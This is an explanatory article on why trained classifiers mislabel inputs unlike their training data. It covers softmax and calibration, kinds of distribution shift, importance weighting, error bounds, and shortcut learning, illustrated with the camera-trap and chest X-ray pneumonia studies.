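# Why classifiers mislabel inputs unlike their training examples, and what repeated retraining does

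## How a classifier learns from a fixed set of examples

A classifier is a computer program that takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and returns one label from a fixed list. A spam filter has two labels, while a clinical tool that picks among candidate diagnoses may have dozens. Developers usually build a modern classifier from correctly labeled examples rather than writing its rules by hand. They run a training procedure that adjusts the program until its labels mostly match those on the examples. The trained classifier usually works well on new inputs that are similar to the examples. It also returns labels for inputs that resemble none of them, and those labels are often wrong.

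The list of possible labels is the label set, and each label names a class. A training example is an input paired with its correct label, and the training set is the collection of these examples. Features are the measurable properties of an input that the classifier uses, such as the brightness of each pixel or the number of times a word occurs in an email.

Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives an example in which abalone, a kind of sea snail, are classified as male or female by a single feature, the number of rings on the shell. On the book's slightly simplified data, the rule with the fewest mistakes labels a snail male if it has at most 8 rings and female if it has 9 or more. Even this rule makes many mistakes, because males and females have similar numbers of rings. In general, a feature helps only to the extent that its distribution differs between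 the classes, according to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University. If the distributions are identical, no method can do better than guessing from how common each class is.

### Training, step by step

The snail rule needs one cut-off, which a person could find by counting. A photograph has thousands of pixels, so the training procedure has to find the rule. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, works through a small example with four-pixel images and the labels cat, chicken and dog. For each label, the classifier stores one weight per pixel and one constant, which makes 15 numbers in all. To score each label, it multiplies each pixel's brightness by that label's weight for the pixel, then adds up the results and the constant. The technical word for this score is "logit".

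Suppose the scores for some image come out as 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. These are not probabilities. They sum to 3.5, and with other weights some of them could be negative. The softmax function converts them:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

Here $o_j$ is the score for label $j$, and the sum in the denominator is over all labels. The three exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35. Dividing each by their total of 13.09 gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, so the classifier returns "chicken". The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all three scores would not change them. They sum to one for any input.

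The procedure then compares these probabilities with the true label, usually by computing the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If the image shows a chicken, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is about 2.3. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the correct label approaches one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

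The last step is to adjust the weights. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each score, which is the probability minus 1 for the correct label and the probability itself for every other label. For the chicken image, the slopes are 0.21 for cat, −0.31 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. The procedure moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, which raises the chicken score and lowers the other two. The cat score falls about twice as much as the dog score because the classifier gave cat about twice as much probability. Weights attached to bright pixels move further than weights attached to dark ones. The procedure repeats this over the whole training set, usually in small batches and many times over, to lower the average loss.

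Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which responds to even a tiny change in one weight. Such a change usually alters no label, so the number of mistakes stays the same and can't be used to work out which way to adjust the weight.

A deep neural network has many layers of computation between the pixels and the scores. The last layer still computes a weighted sum for each label and passes the sums through softmax, but its inputs are features instead of raw pixels. The earlier layers learned these features from the training set by the same kind of small adjustments.

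A trained classifier divides the space of all possible inputs into regions, one for each label. The decision boundary between two regions is the set of inputs where the two labels' scores tie. The boundaries are flat if the scores are weighted sums of pixels, and can curve if a deep network computes them. Either way, the regions cover the entire space, so even inputs that fit none of the labels are assigned one.

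### A numerical example with two classes

The later arguments are easier to check in a case with one feature, x. In each class, x follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −1 for class A and +1 for class B. The two classes are equally common.

The best rule returns B when x is above 0 and A when it is below, so the decision boundary is x = 0, where the two bell curves cross. The rule mislabels an input from class A if it lies more than one standard deviation above the class's centre, which happens 15.9% of the time. By symmetry, it also mislabels 15.9% of class B. Hardt and Recht derive the general formula for two bell curves any distance apart; here the distance is two standard deviations. No rule that uses x alone can do better, since the classes overlap, and more training examples would only locate the boundary more exactly.

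The rule can also work from probabilities. At any value of x, the true probability that the input belongs to B is

$$P(B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x}}$$

which is what softmax gives for two labels whose scores differ by 2x. This probability is 0.5 at x = 0 and about 0.73 at x = 0.5. A threshold is the value that the probability must reach before the classifier returns B. A threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest mistakes overall, but an operator may care more about one kind of mistake than the other.

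Let B be the property the operator is looking for, such as a disease. A false positive is an A that the classifier labels B, and a false negative is a B that it labels A. The false positive rate is the share of A inputs labeled B, and the false negative rate is the share of B inputs labeled A. If a false positive does harm $c_+$ and a false negative does harm $c_-$, the average harm is lowest when the classifier labels an input B whenever the probability of B is at least $c_+/(c_+ + c_-)$. This threshold is 0.5 when the two harms are equal, and 0.1 when missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

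Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other:

| Classifier returns B above | False positive rate | False negative rate | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = −0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| x = 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| x = 0.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| x = 1 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 26.1% |

The last column is a plain average only because A and B are equally common. In general, each rate is weighted by how common its class is, so the total depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that truly have the property.

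### Why a held-out test predicts performance

To justify expecting a rule fitted to old examples to work on new inputs, people usually assume that every training example and every later input is an independent draw from the same probability distribution. Statisticians abbreviate this assumption to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. The distribution behind the training examples is called the training distribution. Hardt and Recht illustrate the idea with voters, where each draw picks one person at random from everyone eligible to vote in the United States. They also point out that this is hard in practice, since some people decline to respond, populations change, and it is far from obvious what a random sample of spoken English sentences would be.

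A classifier's success on its training set is little evidence that it will label new inputs correctly. A program that stored every training image with its label could look up the answers and score 100% on those images, but it would have to guess on any new one. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training, as a test set, and run the finished classifier on them. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* explains that this works because the classifier does not depend on the test examples. As in an opinion poll, the share of mistakes in a random sample then approximates the share in the whole population.

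The estimate is also about as precise as a poll of the same size. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, about 10,000 test examples are enough to estimate the true error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, or roughly 15,000 under a stricter bound that does not rely on a large-sample approximation. For the rule in the two-class example, a test on 10,000 inputs would give an error rate between about 15.1% and 16.6% 95% of the time. Developers can make the estimate unreliable by reusing the test set. If they try twenty classifiers on it, one may score well by luck, and if they design a new classifier in response to the last one's score, the new classifier is no longer independent of the test set.

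A test score estimates the error rate only for inputs from the same source as the test set, just as a poll of French voters gives no estimate for Japan. In the two-class example, inputs above x = 6 make up only about one in seven million. A second classifier could agree with the first everywhere below 6 and return A for everything above it, and the two would have practically the same error rate. A training or test set of 10,000 inputs would almost certainly contain none on which they differ. Hardt and Recht note that in their own version of the example, mistakes in such remote regions barely change the expected loss. If a new source then starts to deliver many inputs above 6, the test score does not help choose between the two classifiers.

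A classifier may do well on inputs from a different distribution, but the test set provides no evidence that it will. Expecting it to do well requires a further assumption about how the new distribution relates to the old one, which the test set cannot justify. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) started from the observation that classifiers in real use tend to fail when the two distributions differ.

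### Confidence and calibration

The error rate is an average over many inputs. For a single input, the classifier also supplies its confidence, the probability it gives to the label it chooses. In the chicken example this was 0.69. An operator can use the number only if it corresponds to something, and calibration is the name for that correspondence. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Formally, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if

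$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where $Y$ is the true label, $\hat{Y}$ the label the classifier chooses and $\hat{P}$ its confidence. If only four of ten predictions at confidence 0.7 turn out right, to take a case from *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), the classifier is miscalibrated at that level.

To measure how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, researchers sort test predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose half of a classifier's predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and 80% of them are right, while the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and 60% are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the expected calibration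 error is 0.05.

Cross-entropy gives some reason to hope for good calibration. If a blurry photo has a 60% chance of showing a shirt and a 40% chance of showing a T-shirt, the expected loss is lowest when the classifier reports exactly those probabilities. Measured calibration has varied among trained networks. Guo and colleagues found the networks of their day overconfident, while *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found some later families both accurate and well calibrated.

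Calibration is a weak requirement, which a classifier can meet without using its input. In the two-class example, a classifier that reports the true probability at each x is perfectly calibrated, but so is one that ignores x and always returns B with a confidence of 0.5, since half of all inputs are Bs. Calibration also depends on the distribution of inputs and labels, because the probability in its definition is taken over that distribution. If A inputs became nine times as common as B inputs, for instance, a confidence of 73% in B at x = 0.5 would be right only 23% of the time.

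### An input that fits no label

In each of these cases, one of the available labels was correct. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a classifier that is trained to tell cats from dogs and then given a picture of an airplane, for which neither label is correct. The classifier computes a cat score and a dog score from the pixels, as it would for any picture. Softmax turns the scores into two probabilities that sum to one, and the classifier outputs the label with the higher probability. Even a classifier that labeled every cat and dog correctly would label the airplane a cat or a dog, because it has no other label to choose.

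## What makes an input out-of-distribution

The airplane is an easy case because nothing in a training set of cats and dogs looks like one. For harder cases, the usual definition compares two sources of data. Let $p(x, y)$ be the probability of input $x$ with correct label $y$ under the training distribution, and let $q(x, y)$ be the same probability for the source of the inputs the classifier receives later. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) counts the later data as out-of-distribution (OOD) whenever $p$ and $q$ differ. An OOD input is any input from a source that differs in this way.

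Taken literally, this definition covers almost everything. No two hospitals have exactly the same mix of patients, so a diagnostic tool moved from one to the other is out-of-distribution even if it makes no more mistakes than before. Farquhar and Gal criticize the definition in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, and worry that researchers will believe they have made general progress on OOD data when it holds only in limited cases. It is more useful to state which part of the distribution has changed.

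### Four kinds of change

The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

$p(x)$ is how often each input occurs, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that label $y$ is correct for input $x$. $p(y)$ is the share of inputs in class $y$, and $p(x \mid y)$ is the distribution of inputs within that class. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies shifts by which of these distributions changes.

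In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y \mid x)$ does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In Amos Storkey's example, from a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues), a public smoking ban changes how much people smoke but not the risk of lung cancer for a person with given smoking habits.

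A covariate shift can raise a classifier's error rate even when everything the classifier learned is still correct. Suppose that in the two-class example, inputs from a new source are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, while the probability of B at each value stays the same. The boundary at 0 is still the best one, but the error rate rises from 15.9% to 38% because all the new inputs fall where the classes overlap most.

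In label shift, $p(y)$ changes while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. Storkey gives the example of a spam filter, where the share of spam in the mail changes but spam looks the same as before. If A becomes nine times as common as B in the two-class example, the old rule still mislabels 15.9% of each class, so its overall error rate stays the same. But only 37% of its "B" answers are now right, and moving the boundary from 0 to 1.10 would cut the overall error rate to 7.0%. An operator who knows the new class shares can make this correction without retraining. Operators can also cause label shift by changing the mix of classes in the training set.

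In concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes, though the inputs may not. Suppose doctors lower the blood pressure at which they diagnose hypertension. The label for a reading between the old and new cut-offs changes from "healthy" to "hypertensive". In the extreme case, the two labels are swapped, and the rule that was right 84.1% of the time is now wrong 84.1% of the time. Nobody could detect this from the inputs alone, because they have not changed.

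New-class inputs, such as the airplane, belong to a class that the label set lacks.

| Kind | What changes | Case | Is the right label on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | Daytime vision model at night | Yes |
| Label shift | $p(y)$ | More spam in the mail | Yes |
| Concept shift | $p(y \mid x)$ | New cut-off for hypertension | Yes, but the classifier learned a different one |
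| New-class inputs | Which classes occur | Airplane among cats and dogs | No |

The names vary between authors. Li and colleagues call the airplane a semantic shift, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* uses the arrival of a new class as an example of label shift, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) puts new classes under feature shift, its name for covariate shift. Some researchers reserve "OOD" for new classes alone, as *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes, and others include changes of style or context. These distinctions matter because the kinds of shift call for different responses. Ideally, a classifier would still label a dog photographed at night "dog" but give the airplane no label.

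Real changes also tend to combine these kinds of change. Storkey asks whether a company that develops recognition software for its own cameras can sell it for use on others. If a new camera adds 0.2 to every reading in the two-class example, the class centers move to −0.8 and 1.2, and both $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ change. Preparing the training set carelessly can have similar effects. People who collect handwriting may throw out illegible characters, and if some letters are illegible more often than others, the training set ends up with too few of those letters and only legible versions of them.

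### Rare, ambiguous and altered inputs

A rare input is not necessarily OOD. In the two-class example, about one B in 740 lies above x = 4. Such an input is an outlier, but it comes from the training distribution, and a large enough training set would contain several. Li and colleagues also note that an outlier may come from a low-density region of the training distribution, without any distribution shift.

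An input is ambiguous when two or more labels are plausible. In the two-class example, the most ambiguous input is x = 0, on the decision boundary. It is also the most typical input, because the combined density of the two classes is highest there. Uncertainty about the label is therefore a poor sign that an input comes from a different distribution. In Li and colleagues' experiments, trained networks make very uncertain predictions on some in-distribution images.

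Ordinary mistakes, such as an A at x = 0.3 that the rule labels B, need no shift either.

To create an adversarially altered input, an attacker makes small changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, and picks changes that push it across a decision boundary. The result is formally OOD because the training source does not include the attacker. Good accuracy on night photographs is little evidence of safety against attack, because those photographs are not designed to exploit the classifier's weak points.

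These distinctions matter when building a detector. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) calls OOD detection "notoriously ill-defined" and separates two goals that researchers have pursued under that name. One is to find inputs from new classes, and the other is to find inputs that the classifier gets wrong. A detector built for either goal can ignore a correctly labeled night photograph, but only one built to catch wrong answers needs to flag an ordinary mistake.

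*OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, treats a drop in a model's performance as evidence that data are OOD, because outsiders cannot compare the training and test distributions when a company keeps its training data secret. This is a reasonable workaround, but if "OOD" means "the model does worse on it", then being OOD cannot explain why the model does worse.

### Near and far

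Researchers call an out-of-distribution input "near" if it resembles the training data in some way and "far" if it does not. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a wolf is near and an airplane is far. But resemblance has no single scale. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023) separate visual similarity from similarity of meaning. A wolf is close to a dog in both. A mop can look very much like certain dogs but is unrelated to them in meaning, while a tortoise is an animal and often a pet but looks like neither a dog nor a cat. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues also complain that most detection methods are tested on data that differs from the training data in arbitrary ways, and that the best methods already score almost perfectly on these tests. A method's results on far inputs are weak evidence of how well it detects near ones.

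### Four hard cases

A cow on a beach is still a cow, so the right label is available, and a source that supplies many such photographs shows covariate shift. It is less clear whether a single such photograph is out-of-distribution. If the training source produces a beach cow once in ten thousand photographs, it may just be a rare input.

A photograph of a cat beside a dog has two correct labels, but the classifier can return only one. If the people who built the training set labeled such pictures by the larger animal, there is a right answer and the classifier could learn it. If they threw such pictures out, $p(x)$ is zero for them and $p(y \mid x)$ is undefined, because a conditional probability is defined only for inputs that can occur. We then can't ask whether the right label has changed, because there was no original label, and someone has to decide what it should be.

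Cartoons raise a similar difficulty. Li and colleagues list the change from natural images to cartoon versions as a covariate shift, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* does the same for a classifier trained on photographs of dogs and then given drawings of them. Both assume that a drawing of a dog should be labeled "dog". That is right for a program that sorts picture books, but wrong for a camera that counts the dogs in a shelter, where a cartoon on a visitor's T-shirt belongs to no class. The kind of shift therefore depends on the classifier's task as well as the pixels, which seems to support Ahmed and Courville's (2020) view, in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, that the distinctions of practical interest are ones of meaning within a specified context.

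Finally, almost every photograph is new in the sense that no training image matches it pixel for pixel. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) makes the much stronger claim that, in high dimensions, a new input almost never lies in the convex hull of the training set (the set of all weighted averages of training inputs). For points spread evenly through a ball with $d$ dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the training set has more than roughly $2^{d/2}/d$ examples. With 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion examples.

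They found much the same with real images. They ran ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, through a trained network and kept 30 of its 512 features, chosen at random. Only 1% of 100,000 test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. Yet networks do very well on test images like these. In-distribution inputs are normally new, even in this strong geometric sense, so newness cannot be what makes an input OOD.

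### Whether a single input can be out-of-distribution

By the definition, "out-of-distribution" describes where an input came from, and two sources can produce the same input. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give the example of a training source that produces numbers from a bell curve centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a new source that produces numbers from a much narrower curve with the same center. Suppose the narrow curve has a standard deviation of 0.1. A reading of 0.05 from the new source is OOD, but it is also among the most typical values for the training source, so a search for unusual values will miss it. Twenty readings in a row between −0.2 and 0.2 would stand out, because the training source would produce such a run only about once in $10^{16}$ attempts.

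For one reading, the best anyone can do is to compare how well the two sources account for it. Let $r(x) = q(x)/p(x)$ be the ratio of the two input densities, and let $\alpha$ be the share of all inputs that come from the new source. Then

$$P(\text{new source} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha\, r(x)}}$$

At x = 0.05 the ratio is about 8.8. If 1% of inputs come from the new source, the probability that this one does is about 8%. The calculation needs $q$, which an operator rarely knows in advance. Zhang and Wischik argue that many practical detectors in effect use a stand-in for $q$, even where their designers did not think of them that way.

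Flagging inputs whose density under $p$ is low removes the need for $q$, but someone still has to choose a boundary. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes OOD inputs as whatever part of the input space lies outside the in-distribution part. A bell curve has some density everywhere, so it has no natural edge to separate the two parts. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that there are infinitely many ways to choose a region containing 95% of a distribution.

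Density also depends on how the input is represented. Replacing each number with its percentile, for instance, loses no information but gives every value the same density, so none looks unusual. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a sound method should produce the same result under any such change of representation. According to a summary by appliedAI TransferLab, reviewers for the machine learning conference ICLR rejected the paper mainly because they disagreed with this principle. Their objection is understandable, since a good choice of features may encode real knowledge about what counts as unusual. But then the result depends on the choice of features as much as on the density. The ratio $r(x)$ avoids the problem, because changing the representation multiplies $q(x)$ and $p(x)$ by the same factor.

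We can be certain that a single input came from a different source only if the training source could not have produced it. For example, if the training source produces only grayscale images, a color photograph must have come from another source. Otherwise, "out-of-distribution" describes a source, and calling one input out-of-distribution is a guess about which source it came from.

### Correcting covariate shift with weights

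The same ratio $r(x)$ offers a repair for covariate shift. The average loss on the new source is a sum over inputs and labels, and multiplying and dividing by $p(x)$ turns it into an average over the old one:

$$\sum_{x,y} q(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,r(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

Here $\ell(x,y)$ is the loss on input $x$ with label $y$. A developer can therefore train for the new source without new labels by multiplying each old example's loss by $r(x)$, a method called importance weighting.

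Suppose 90% of the training images show daytime and 10% show night, while the new source has 30% day and 70% night. Each day image gets a weight of 1/3 and each night image a weight of 7. A classifier that mislabels 5% of day images and 40% of night images has an error rate of 8.5% on the old source. The weighted average of its errors on the old source is 29.5%, which equals its error rate on the new source.

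Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proved that with enough data these weights are best if the model is too simple to express the true relationship. If the model can express it, equal weights are best. Storkey illustrates the difference with a straight line fitted to curved data. Weighting makes the line fit well where the new inputs lie but badly elsewhere, while a curve that fits everywhere does not need weighting. Storkey concludes that weighting saves computation and does not correct a real error in the model. That seems right when data are plentiful and the model is flexible, though few developers can be sure of both.

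Weighting reduces precision. In the example, only 100 of the 1,000 training images were taken at night, and they carry 70% of the total weight. By the usual formula for weighted samples, the 1,000 images give about as much precision as 200 equally weighted ones. If the training source had no night images at all, $p(x)$ would be zero for them, the ratio would be undefined, and there would be no labeled night examples to weight. The method also assumes that $p(y \mid x)$ has stayed the same.

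### A bound on the error after a shift

A second result does not assume that the right labels stay the same. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a set of classifiers $H$ with two labels, such as all those that one network could become with different weights. For every classifier $h$ in the set,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(p, q) + \lambda$$

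The first term on the right is the error rate on the old source, which an ordinary test set estimates. The second measures how different the two sources are by comparing how often pairs of classifiers in $H$ disagree on each. Half of $d$ is the largest gap, over all pairs, between the disagreement rate on old inputs and the rate on new ones, and it lies between 0 and 1. The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the error rates on the two sources for $h^*$, the classifier in $H$ with the smallest such sum.

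On the new source, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new inputs is at most their rate on old inputs plus the gap. On old inputs, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these facts proves the bound.

The main advantage of this distance is that it needs no labels. A developer can estimate a distance of this kind by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If that classifier does no better than chance, the distance is close to zero. Ben-David and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that uses the largest gap over every possible set of inputs, but nobody can estimate that gap accurately from a finite sample, and it makes the bound larger than necessary. Their example of a promising case is moving a spam filter to a new user. People mostly agree on what spam is, so some filter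 should work well for everyone and $\lambda$ should be small.

When classes overlap, the bound is loose even for tiny shifts. For the camera that adds 0.2 to every reading, let $H$ contain every rule that returns B above some cut-off. The old error is 15.9% and the distance term is 4.8%. The best shared rule has a cut-off of 0.1 and an error of 16.0% on each source, so $\lambda$ is 32.0%. The bound comes to 53%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, while the actual error on the new camera is 16.3%.

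For large shifts, the bound can be too loose to rule out any error rate. Suppose the new source delivers only inputs above x = 6. The distance term is then almost 1, so the bound exceeds 100%. The rule is almost never wrong if the old relationship between x and the label still holds for these inputs, but always wrong if they are all really A's. The unlabeled inputs and the distance are the same in both cases. Only $\lambda$ differs, and estimating it requires labels from the new source.

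Estimating the distance from samples adds a further penalty, which grows with the VC dimension of $H$, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in $H$ can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million unlabeled inputs from each source, the penalty at 95% confidence is about 0.68. Modern networks generally have a far higher VC dimension.

The theorem does not cover new classes, since it assumes that one of the two labels is right. One could extend it by counting any label given to an airplane as a mistake. If airplanes made up 30% of the new inputs, every classifier in $H$ would be wrong on at least 30% of them, and $\lambda$ could not fall below 0.3, no matter how good the features were or how large the training set was.

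## Which similarities a classifier relies on

A classifier labels a new input by its similarity to the training examples, but any two things are similar in some ways and different in others. A photograph of a cow on a beach resembles the training photographs of cows in the outline of the body, and those of seals in the sand and water around it. The label depends on which of these similarities the classifier's weights measure.

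### Many rules fit the same examples

The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented color word. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who concludes from this evidence that all emeralds are green will expect those first examined after that date to be green, while someone who concludes from the same evidence that all emeralds are grue will expect them to be blue.

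Goodman argued that whether a definition mentions a date depends on the vocabulary we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to dismiss it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, green otherwise) would need a date to define "green". In the two-class example, the classifier that departs from the usual rule only above x = 6 follows a rule like "grue", with x = 6 in place of the date.

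In 1996, David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that every learning algorithm makes the same share of mistakes on inputs outside its training set when averaged over all possible labelings with equal weight. For example, there are eight possible images of three pixels that are each black or white, and 2⁸ = 256 ways to give each image one of two labels. A training set that covers six of the images rules out all but four of these labelings, one for each way of labeling the remaining two images. Whatever labels a classifier gives those two, it gets both right under one of the four labelings, one right under two of them, and neither right under the last. On average it is right half the time, the same as flipping a coin.

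Almost all of the labelings in the theorem's average are noise, in which a photograph and a slightly brighter copy of it have different labels half the time. Real data are far from arbitrary. A brighter photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so an algorithm that favors smooth and simple rules does far better than chance. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect learning to fail, but it does show that success depends on a match between the world and the rules an algorithm favors, as well as on the examples.

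Even so, more than one rule fits the regularities in real data. "Cows have this shape" and "cows stand on grass" are both simple and true of most photographs of cows.

### What selects one rule

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network on images that each showed a star or a moon. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules label every such image correctly: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. On images where position no longer matched the label, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned to go by position.

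Nothing in the training set favors shape over position, though most people would go by shape. The network relied on position because of its design. It was fully connected, so each pixel had its own weights, and what the network learned about a shape in one corner did not carry over to the same shape in another. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies one small set of weights at every position in the image, would not have learned the position rule.

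Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that make some rules easier to learn than others. Geirhos and colleagues list four sources of it: the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimization procedure. In optimization, for example, large training steps favor simple patterns that many examples share, while small ones make it easier for a network to memorize individual examples. Collecting more data rarely removes the need for such assumptions, and Geirhos and colleagues write that data "cannot replace making assumptions".

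The position rule is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training set but not in general. A held-out test does not expose it, because the test images contain the same coincidence. Some shortcuts are easy for a person to spot, as when a network labeled a lush hillside with no animals "herd of grazing sheep". Texture is a less obvious shortcut. Standard networks label a picture of a cat with elephant skin "elephant", because texture was enough to separate the classes in ordinary photographs.

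### How training arrives at a shortcut

The weight adjustments from the chicken example explain why a network that has found a shortcut usually keeps it. Take a classifier that separates cows from other animals by two features, the animal's shape $s$ and the amount of grass $g$. In the training set, every cow stands on grass, with $s = 1$ and $g = 3$, and every other animal stands elsewhere, with $s = -1$ and $g = -3$. Grass has the larger values because it fills more of the picture. The score for "cow" is

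$$z = w_s s + w_g g$$

and the probability of "cow" is $1/(1 + e^{-z})$.

Both weights start at zero, so the first cow gets a probability of 0.5. The slope of the loss is the probability minus 1, or −0.5, and each weight moves in proportion to its feature. The grass feature is three times as large as the shape feature, so its weight grows three times as fast. Multiplying each weight by its feature makes the grass term nine times as large as the shape term, or nine tenths of the score. When the training cows reach a probability of 0.99, their score is 4.6, with 4.1 from grass and 0.5 from shape. A cow on a beach, with $s = 1$ and $g = -3$, gets a score of −3.7 and a probability of 2.5%.

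Shape alone would have been enough to label every training image correctly. But at a probability of 0.99 the slope is only −0.01, a fiftieth of its starting value, so the weights barely change. Any further changes keep the weights in the same ratio, because shape and grass indicate the same label in every training example and no example can correct the balance.

A single beach cow in the training set would begin to correct it. Its slope would be −0.975, nearly a hundred times that of an ordinary cow, and it would raise the shape weight and lower the grass weight. This is the basic argument for varied training data. The arithmetic is much more complicated in real networks because they learn their own features, but examples that contradict a shortcut still have a much larger loss than examples that agree with it.

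Sometimes even the best classifier for the training distribution uses a shortcut. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that the image lacks, so a classifier that ignored the ink would probably score worse on a held-out test. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and contrast it with underspecification, in which many rules score equally well on the training distribution and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

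### Animals in new places

How many errors such cues cause in practice depends on how often they fail. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured this in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* using camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. The background at each camera hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the scene. Their data set has 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. They trained a network on images taken on even-numbered days at ten of the locations, then tested it on images from odd-numbered days at the same locations and on images from nine locations not used in training.

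The network mislabeled 19.1% of the animals at familiar locations and 41.0% at new ones. The new locations were in the same region and had much the same animals. The overall mix of classes was also similar, so label shift probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But each location had its own mix, so a network that recognizes the location can narrow down the possible animals.

Cues other than background also failed. When Beery and colleagues cropped every image to the animal, the error rates were much lower, at 8.1% for familiar locations and 19.6% for new ones, but the rate for new locations was still more than double. Cropping removes most of the scenery but leaves differences in lighting, camera and angle. They split the images by alternating days because splitting them at a single date made the test harder even at the same cameras, as the vegetation and the animals changed with the season.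 Their images remain in use. *WildIng* (2026) tests a wildlife model of the same name on them and on photographs from the Serengeti.

### X-rays from other hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a case where the shortcut was the hospital where an X-ray was taken. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network in Indiana. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

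A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%), so Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases but only 20% of the other X-rays. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, without looking at their contents, gave an AUC of 0.861, and networks could identify the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the images. When Zech and colleagues scored the combined network on each hospital separately, so that knowing the hospital no longer helped, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as that of a network trained on that hospital alone.

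They then built training sets with controlled pneumonia rates at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its score rose on its own test set but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that the difference in rates created the shortcut. The same can happen whenever operators merge data from different sources.

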